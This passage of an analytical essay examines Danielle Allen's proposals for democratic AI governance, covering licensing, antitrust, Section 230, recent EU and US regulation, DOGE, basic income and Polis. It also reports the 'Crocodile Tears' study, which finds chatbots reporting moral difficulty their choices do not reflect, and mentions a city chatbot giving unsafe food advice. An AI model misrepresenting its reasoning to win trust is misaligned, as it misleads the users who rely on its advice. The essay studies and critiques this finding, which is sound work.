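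Licensing is also in tension with Allen and Weyl's warning that attempts to contain AI tend to leave development to a few companies. A rich laboratory can afford the lawyers and tests more easily than a small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses, which might spare small developers. Allen and colleagues try to limit the concentration of development with public computing power and antitrust enforcement.

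In their funding statement, the authors thank Microsoft, among others, for supporting the GETTING-Plurality network. This is direct evidence that Microsoft gave financial support, which the network's lists of partners left uncertain. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, was openly calling for licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The connection is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the authors, because the antitrust enforcement they recommend could hurt the company.

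To block bad actors, the paper recommends tools that confirm where a recording came from or identify it as synthetic. It also recommends an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global policy on money laundering. States would share information about security incidents and promise not to be the first to use AI weapons against civilians or critical infrastructure. This promise would be hard to enforce in cyberspace, where attackers can often hide their identities.

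The authors call for government research funding to steer AI toward public goods, such as personalized education, cancer research and ways for citizens to take part in politics. They believe most AI policies give too much attention to risk and too little to such opportunities. In Harvard Kennedy School's *AI can make governing better instead of worse*, Allen and Mark Fagan later argued that AI can help governments serve citizens if officials test it, introduce it carefully and regulate it. The page also mentions a city chatbot that told restaurant owners they could serve food that rodents had gnawed.

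To staff this work, the Roadmap proposes that universities with many science and engineering students encourage graduates to spend part of their careers in national service. Agencies would include people trained in ethics on their AI teams. The Roadmap suggests scholarships and public research money as incentives, but an expectation of service is a mild remedy when AI companies can offer far higher salaries.

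The last task is to strengthen democratic control. The authors argue that moving power from companies to agencies achieves little unless the public can hold the agencies accountable. They recommend nonpartisan primaries and either ranked-choice voting or approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. These systems may discourage candidates from attacking one another and so reduce the incentive to flood a campaign with toxic AI-generated content. The authors also want public and philanthropic money to pay for bringing online deliberation tools into government.

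### What the network asked of the White House

Before the Roadmap, members of the GETTING-Plurality Research Network sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy three memos covering democracy, national security and economic growth. *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the network, summarizes them. The security memo sorted AI systems into tiers by hazard. The Roadmap reuses some material from the memos.

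The network wrote to the same office again in 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. Its comment (GETTING-Plurality Research Network, 2025) lists three of the Roadmap's authors, Sarah Hubbard, Shlomit Wagman and Allison Stanger, as contributors, but not Allen. The network repeats the proposals for public computing, national service and a body like the Financial Action Task Force, and asks the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute. But it presents public computing as a "national security imperative" and does not mention voting reform. It also asks officials only to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary", whereas the Roadmap called for licensing.

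The milder wording may reflect only a judgment about what this administration would read. Even so, it shows how much a regulatory proposal depends on who holds office. Allen made that dependence the center of her argument in 2026.

### Allen's case for political reform first

In the 2026 interview, Gultasli asked Allen what reforms would allow democratic governments to regulate AI on constitutional principles. Allen answered that the United States needed to reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights. She said that people who ask which regulation would rein in a technology company are "operating at the wrong level". She thinks that regulations are easy enough to devise, but that power in the United States lies with people who are "in bed with the tech companies". In her view, the public can regulate the companies once it holds power.

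Allen's 2026 position changes the emphasis of the Roadmap more than its theory. The 2024 paper already made public control a condition of success, and it mentioned voter suppression and undisclosed campaign money in passing. But its formal recommendations on elections dealt with how voters choose among candidates. In 2026 Allen gave priority to the more basic questions of who can vote and who pays for campaigns.

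Allen also wants new antitrust action. She compares the present with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when industrial monopolies sought control of politics as well as markets, and reformers such as Louis Brandeis fought to break them up. She also cites an older precedent, the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow and then struggled to control. She expects nation-states to win the coming struggle with global technology companies, because people still live in particular places and care about their communities. She welcomes Europe's efforts to build up its own technology companies. More competitors would weaken each company's political influence, but they might race one another to release products before testing them properly.

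The history of antitrust complicates the case for political reform first, because American reformers took on the monopolies without waiting for a fully democratic system. Carvão and colleagues trace modern American regulation to bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, and the Federal Trade Commission, founded in 1914. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil. These events came before American women won the vote nationwide in 1920, and while Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. Reformers of the time did, however, win some limits on corporate campaign money.

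Allen next proposes a "bill of rights against the powers of AI". She argues that existing rights, such as freedom of association and protection from warrantless searches, already apply to AI, and that legal scholars should spell out how to protect them when surveillance is cheap. However, the US Bill of Rights restrains governments, and much of the power that worries Allen belongs to companies. Her document would therefore also need to bind private firms, as she wants it to and as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. She also values the lawsuits that authors have brought against Anthropic and other AI companies over the use of their books. Courts can hear such cases without waiting for Congress to change.

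### Liability for algorithms

Allen wants platforms to be held liable as newspapers are. Congress would have to change Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a platform is not the publisher of what its users post. Allen thinks courts and lawmakers have wrongly treated a company's decision to promote a post as if it were the user's speech.

Her colleagues Stanger, Tang and Lanier (2024) pursue this further in *Sunset and Renew*, which proposes letting Section 230 expire and replacing it with a law that holds companies responsible when their algorithms cause demonstrable harm. Stanger argued against the current law before a House committee in April 2024 (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). The following month, Representative Frank Pallone described a bipartisan draft bill to end Section 230 after 2025 (*Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*).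 In 2026, after that date had passed, Allen was still describing the exemption as a problem.

Allen has also testified in Congress, though on a different subject, before a committee on reforming Congress. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics announced her appearance in *Danielle Allen Testifying Before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*.

Techdirt's *Congressional Testimony On Section 230 Was So Wrong* attacks Stanger and Lanier's reasoning. They seemed to expect that without Section 230, platforms would moderate content better and also moderate only by First Amendment standards. These hopes conflict because the First Amendment protects a lot of abuse and falsehood that most users want removed.

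Allen's comparison with newspapers is also imperfect because newspaper editors read an article before they print it, while a platform ranks millions of posts that no employee has seen. A platform that faced liability for each post might remove anything doubtful, including true accusations against powerful people. Defamation law also covers only false statements that damage someone's reputation, so it may not cover a false claim about when the polls close. Liability for demonstrable harm could cover more, but lawmakers would have to define the harm and show how an algorithm caused it.

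### What Europe and the United States have done since

Allen pointed to Europe's GDPR and AI Act as proof that liberal democracies can regulate technology companies. She reasoned that the American failure to do so is therefore political and need not be permanent. In *Framework for Democratic AI Governance*, Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026) are less satisfied with Europe's record. They see a widening gap between "legal ambition and governing reality", with power still moving to a few private companies.

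The EU has since delayed some of the AI Act's most important duties. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment also tightened the law in one respect, by banning apps that make fake nude images. But the high-risk list in the draft that Allen and colleagues used includes software that predicts reoffending and software that helps judges apply the law, so the delay affects systems much like the one in their bail example. A delay can be sensible if companies and regulators are not ready, but Europe's experience suggests that a working democracy can pass a strong law and still struggle to apply it.

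The United States has moved in the opposite direction from what Allen's argument might suggest. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government early access to their best models. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

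The government had thus acquired something close to the licensing power that the Roadmap recommended, in the same department, without first reforming campaign finance or voting. It was also willing to use that power against a leading company, which is hard to explain if technology companies simply control the government. Companies may still have unequal influence, and a government can favor some while restraining others.

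The Roadmap called for a regulator with set criteria for release. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* had already objected in June that the requirements were unclear. If officials can block a product under rules that outsiders can't read, they can also reward friendly companies and punish critics. In Allen's terms, that power is domination even when officials use it well. The episode counts against the claim that reform must come before regulation, but it supports her view that the public needs control over whoever regulates.

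Ending corruption would not guarantee that control. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulators tend to end up serving the industries they oversee. A company with billions at stake follows every detail of a rule, while most voters do not. Regulators can come to serve an industry even without bribes or campaign donations, because they rely on its expertise and hire from its staff. The Roadmap's less dramatic proposals would help with this, since an agency with its own engineers and computers depends less on what companies tell it.

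Waiting also has a drawback. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can still change a technology's course early on but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, change is hard. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier safety laws without waiting for national political reform, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* notes.

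The companies have offered their own plans, two of which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared in June. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not stop a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. The institute found that most of what OpenAI's plan would need did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. Congress could start paying for the staff and computers now, while the argument over money and voting rights continues.

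## The 2025 Paris speech on tech power, work and human judgment

The Roadmap's plan depends on well-staffed agencies, but by February 2025 the US government was dismissing their staff. On January 20, President Trump had turned the US Digital Service, the government's in-house technology team, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), as Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (2025) recounts. DOGE then laid off federal workers, shut agencies and halted payments. At the AI, Science, and Society conference in Paris in February, Allen argued that DOGE was putting an extreme ideology into practice, and compared that ideology with two other visions of what technology is for.

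### Three visions of technology

Staff at Allen's center summarized the speech in the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, so the wording is not always hers. In their account, neoreactionaries divide people into the talented and the untalented, and measure talent by technological innovation and business success. The talented would hold power without checks, and corporate states would replace nation-states. The summary does not describe ordinary people's work under this system, but rulers who valued efficiency above all would have little reason to keep a job that a machine could do more cheaply. Citizens would have no secure claim to a share of the wealth or a say in government.

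Allen called the second vision "effective altruism or synthetic technocracy". In it, companies keep control of the technology, and their owners keep growing richer. Automation takes away many people's income, so the state pays everyone a universal basic income. Citizens also keep their political voice through the state.

The third vision is plurality, in which citizens share power and technology complements their abilities. Citizens get a more responsive government and new ways to take part in it. The summary omits who would own the systems or pay for them. In the lab's 2025-26 agenda, Allen listed plural technology separately from reforming the economy "to serve the many, not elite interests", so she does not seem to expect better design to settle who owns the systems.

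Harvard Kennedy School attributes the phrase "replace the modern nation state system with corporate states" to an Atlantic article by Allen. That attribution is doubtful because the same words appear in the Ash Center's summary, which the school may have confused with the article. Allen's remarks elsewhere do support the substance of the phrase. In May 2025 she debated Curtis Yarvin, the blogger best known for neoreactionary ideas. According to Harvard Magazine's *Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin*, she described a choice between renovating democracy and "regime change to unaccountable CEO monarchs", meaning Trump and Elon Musk.

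### Was DOGE carrying out an ideology?

Allen argues that people who think institutions hold back superior leaders have a reason to destroy those institutions and replace them with AI. This would explain why DOGE closed whole agencies instead of trimming their budgets, and it would fit the financial results. DOGE promised to cut federal costs by $2 trillion, but costs rose by $190 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to the Ash Center's *DOCE Beats DOGE* (2026). However, a sincere attempt to save money could have failed in the same way. The brief blames DOGE for concentrating on efficiency before asking what government is for, which is a different diagnosis from Allen's.

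Some evidence suggests a direct connection. Harvard Magazine reported that Vice President Vance has mentioned Yarvin when discussing a purge of the bureaucracy, and Allen pointed out that a Harvard undergraduate was one of DOGE's first employees. In a Wall Street Journal article after the debate, Allen (2025) wrote that Yarvin's influence among Harvard students had surprised her.

Barba-Kay (2025), in *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment*, calls the evidence that Trump officials are following a program of Yarvin's "scant and exaggerated". Barba-Kay is a friend of Allen's and thinks she easily had the better of the debate, but argues that neoreaction is not a coherent body of thought and that officials have picked up a style from Yarvin, in particular a contempt for institutions and a carelessness about consequences. If that is right, "implementation" is too strong a word for what DOGE did,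 even though it did close agencies.

The political scientist Henry Farrell was closer to Allen's view at a panel on "tech oligarchy" that she moderated later in 2025. Farrell saw DOGE as an effort to remake government with Silicon Valley's values and methods. But he also saw the United States moving toward something more like Russia, where a business needed a protector in the government or in organized crime. Companies would then depend on the ruler, which is nearly the opposite of a corporate state.

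### Do technology leaders share one ideology?

In 2020, 98 percent of the technology industry's donations went to Democrats, but by late 2025 nearly three-quarters of its political spending went to Republicans, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*. Few people change their basic convictions that fast, so business interests probably explain part of the shift. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* describes DOGE as the most ambitious product of a partnership between technologists and social conservatives that began and ended in 2025.

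Julie Cohen, a Georgetown law professor who also spoke on the panel, explained the leaders' power without assuming that they agree with each other. Many founders kept majority voting control when their companies sold shares to the public, so other shareholders can't overrule them. Cohen said antitrust law does not reach this arrangement because it targets companies, not personal fortunes. Two founders with opposite politics would be equally free to act on them. Cohen does think the leaders have large ambitions, and in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) she describes space colonization and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as ways for them to define the human future alone. Allen's worry about concentrated power depends only on Cohen's account of control, so it would still hold if the claim about ideology were wrong.

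The label "effective altruism" is less defensible. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its best-known causes are global poverty, animal welfare and large-scale risks, including risks from AI. Its members need not support a basic income in rich countries or corporate control of technology, and many want governments to regulate AI companies strictly. The movement partly resembles the vision Allen described, since some members have encouraged people to earn large fortunes and give them away, and it tends to judge policies by their effects on welfare. But the Ash Center's summary names no effective altruist who holds the whole view. "Synthetic technocracy" is the better name because it describes a set of policies without assigning them to a movement.

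### What a basic income leaves out

Allen's 2023 column had already raised the problem of work. In the passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project, she wrote that people once worried about truck drivers and now had to worry about lawyers, coders and anyone who lives off intellectual property. She wrote that AI would increase productivity "but also supercharge dislocation". The same change can easily cause both. If a law firm can do the same work with half its lawyers, output per lawyer doubles, and the savings go first to the firm's partners and clients.

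A government could tax some of those savings and pay everyone a basic income. In Paris, Allen objected that companies would still control the technology. Where the law treats political spending as speech, as it does in the United States, their owners could use their wealth to gain political influence. People living on the payment could vote, but wealthier people would have more influence over the government that paid them. The danger, according to the summary, is a "segmented, welfare dependent society".

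The loss of work matters here because workers can strike or quit, and an employer who needs them has to bargain. People whose labor nobody needs lose that leverage, even if their income stays the same.

But a basic income would give workers back some leverage. Someone who can live without a job can refuse a bad one, so the payment would reduce employers' power to dominate workers, a gain by Allen's own standard. Much of the political half of her argument also depends on campaign money. If Congress limited that money, as she wants, people on a basic income would be less powerless than she fears, though they would still depend on a payment that a legislature could cut. Her argument is therefore a good reason to want more than a basic income, but not to reject one.

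Allen also believes that people want to be productive according to their own talents and interests. Charlie Covit, a Harvard undergraduate and researcher at her lab, takes this idea further in "Founded on Labor," an essay published on the Ash Center's site as part of *Work in the Age of AI*. The title comes from the first sentence of Italy's 1947 constitution, which calls the country a democratic republic founded on labor. Covit argues that work gives people purpose and a place in society, and that a check can't substitute for it. He draws on a conference that the Allen Lab held in December 2025, where Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass proposed replacing some welfare with a wage subsidy, added to each paycheck, so that every extra hour of low-paid work pays more.

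The economist Betsey Stevenson disagrees about purpose. In a December 2025 lecture, reported in *Stevenson* (2026) from the University of Michigan's Ford School, she said that most American workers do not get meaning from their work, and that people find it in their connections to one another. Her evidence was that people in richer countries report a weaker sense of purpose. This is weak support, because people in poor countries work too. Rich and poor countries also differ in religion, family life and much else, so the comparison can't show what happens to an American who loses a job.

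Even if Stevenson is right about meaning, she has answered Covit but only half of Allen's argument, because someone who finds a job meaningless may still need the bargaining power that comes with it. Stevenson's proposals do more to address the argument about power. She would lower taxes on workers, raise them on capital such as AI, and pay everyone a "digital dividend" out of the profits of data and AI companies. She compares the dividend to the yearly payments Alaskans receive from their state's oil revenue. On this reasoning, people receive the money because they contributed the data AI relies on, so it is closer to a return on property than to welfare. Paying it would also leave the richest owners with less to spend on politics. But Stevenson's plan, as the Ford School describes it, would not give the public the votes that shareholders usually get along with their dividends.

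Allen and Stevenson may agree more about meaning than their dispute suggests. Covit reports that at the December conference Allen put the care economy "at the center of how work is structured". Much of that care is unpaid. If looking after a parent counts as productive, people can contribute without a job, and a basic income would help some of them do so.

### Technology that strengthens judgment

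In the 2026 interview with Gultasli, Allen proposed a broader test for technology: whether it strengthens or weakens human judgment. She wants evaluators to apply the test to new models and tools, but admitted that how to do so is the hard question. She also described judgment as a set of skills that people can learn, including giving the best version of an opponent's argument and relating one's values to the facts of a situation.

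Her examples of technology that passes are Polis and vTaiwan, the Taiwanese consultation process that uses it. Participants in Polis mark one another's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and they can't reply, which prevents the usual quarrels. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that all the groups support. One way is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement for each statement.

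Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. If 90 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one accept a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. A statement that 70 percent of each group accepts scores 0.49. The first statement has more supporters, 76 against 70, and would win a simple vote, but Polis ranks the second higher because it has support in both groups.

Participants can thus discover that they agree with their opponents on some things. This only partly helps with judgment as Allen describes it, because a map of votes shows where people agree but not why, and someone could vote on a hundred statements and still be unable to explain the other side's reasons.

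In 2024 Taiwan tried a method with more discussion. AI-generated advertisements were using the faces and voices of trusted public figures to defraud people, and the government did not want to censor the internet. It sent text messages to a random sample of citizens and brought together a representative group. They discussed in small groups how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable, while AI transcribed and summarized what they said. According to an essay that Tang introduced in The Renovator, Allen's newsletter, their proposals were concrete enough to become law.

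The essay is not a neutral account, since Tang had been Taiwan's digital minister, and it gives no figures on whether the fraud declined. Tang's personal AI agent wrote it after training on Tang's public writing and private correspondence. One reader found it almost impossible to read and asked the newsletter not to do this again. Under Allen's test, it is fair to ask whether handing an essay over to AI weakens its author's judgment. The essay itself warns that people's political abilities weaken when AI makes their decisions for them.

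The essay also presents six design principles that Tang developed with Caroline Green at Oxford and that are easier to check than "judgment". Under these principles, an inspector would ask, for example, whether a named person is accountable for the system, whether people it harms can contest the result and force a repair, and whether the community can shut it down.

### The objection from organized politics

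In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) argue that much research on AI and democracy starts from the wrong picture of politics, in which individuals set their interests aside, reason together for a while and go home. In real politics, people join parties, unions, churches and movements, form their opinions there, and compete for power. The losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. Neither a temporary assembly nor software that finds points of agreement can provide that expectation.

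Farrell and Han's example of a better process is the dispute over the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families. It took ten years to reach a compromise that most of those involved could accept, though not everyone liked it. Farrell and Han also describe ISAIAH, an alliance of religious and community groups in Minnesota. Its members disagreed sharply over abortion when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, but they stayed together because their leaders had spent years meeting and bargaining. The next year, the alliance helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

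Farrell raises this objection as a sympathetic reader, who recommends Allen's democratic theory to politicians in Programmable Mutter's *Anti-liberalism is not the antidote*. Allen also has reason to take the objection seriously, because a map of common ground gives nobody power unless an official or an organization acts on it. Taiwan's deliberation, for example, mattered because a government had promised to listen.

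The objection applies better to some tools than to others. Farrell and Han mainly criticize assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, like the one on scam advertisements, while Polis can be open to anyone, including organized groups with strong interests. They acknowledge that AI might help such groups find common purposes and that they exaggerated the contrast for clarity. Their examples also have drawbacks. Ten years is a long time for people waiting for a kidney, and if a democracy took that long to settle each question about AI, the technology would be gone before it decided.

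### "Crocodile Tears" and moral advice

People also take their dilemmas straight to chatbots. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025), by three researchers from Allen's lab, examines how chatbots handle them. The researchers thank Allen, who is not an author. David Kidd also works at the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, which announced the study in *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026).

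The researchers borrowed an experiment from moral psychology with three kinds of trade-off. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value, such as workers' safety, against an ordinary one, such as profit. A "routine" trade-off involves two ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. A "tragic" trade-off involves two sacred values, as when the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both. In April 2025 the researchers gave one trade-off of each kind to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2, running each model 15 times, for 60 trials in all. The models rated how hard each decision was and marked their preference on a sliding scale.

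| Kind of choice | Average difficulty | Chose option 1 | Undecided | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

Like people, the models rated taboo choices as easy. People in earlier studies found tragic choices the hardest and split about evenly between the options. But the models rated tragic choices about as hard as routine ones and nearly always resolved them the same way, choosing to prevent immediate physical danger, from an unsafe workplace or a flood, over reducing pollution or providing job training. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models report difficulty that their choices do not reflect, and that this might win users' trust.

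Part of this has simpler explanations. The safety option came first in the tragic choices, and Hubbard and colleagues do not report swapping the order. Even in the routine choices, where no sacred value was at stake, the models that took a side picked the first option 26 times out of 29, so some of the agreement may come from a tendency to pick whichever option is listed first. Running one model 15 times is also more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, so we should expect more consistent answers. And someone can sincerely find a choice painful and still always put lives first.

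The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, a press release for the 2026 journal version, describes the choices as "sweeping" and "decisive", but the scale ratings are milder. They averaged 2.65 for tragic choices and 1.48 for taboo ones, where a lower number means a stronger preference for the first option. The models leaned the same way in nearly every tragic case, but less firmly than when the answer was obvious. All four models have since been replaced by much stronger ones, which may behave differently.

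The experiment helps with Allen's test only indirectly, because no human users took part. It can show that a model turns a hard question into a simple answer, but not whether the person reading the answer thinks less carefully. The researchers recommend that models point out the conflict between values and perhaps hold back a recommendation, which would leave the judgment to the user. They also suggest that a model first ask about the user's values. That could work against Allen's aim, since a chatbot that reasons only from what its user already believes gives the user no practice in understanding anyone else.

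A direct test could use Allen's definition of judgment. Researchers could give one group a chatbot's recommendation, give a second group only the considerations on each side, and leave a third to think alone. Everyone would then state the best case against their own decision, and people who hold the opposing view would grade the answers.
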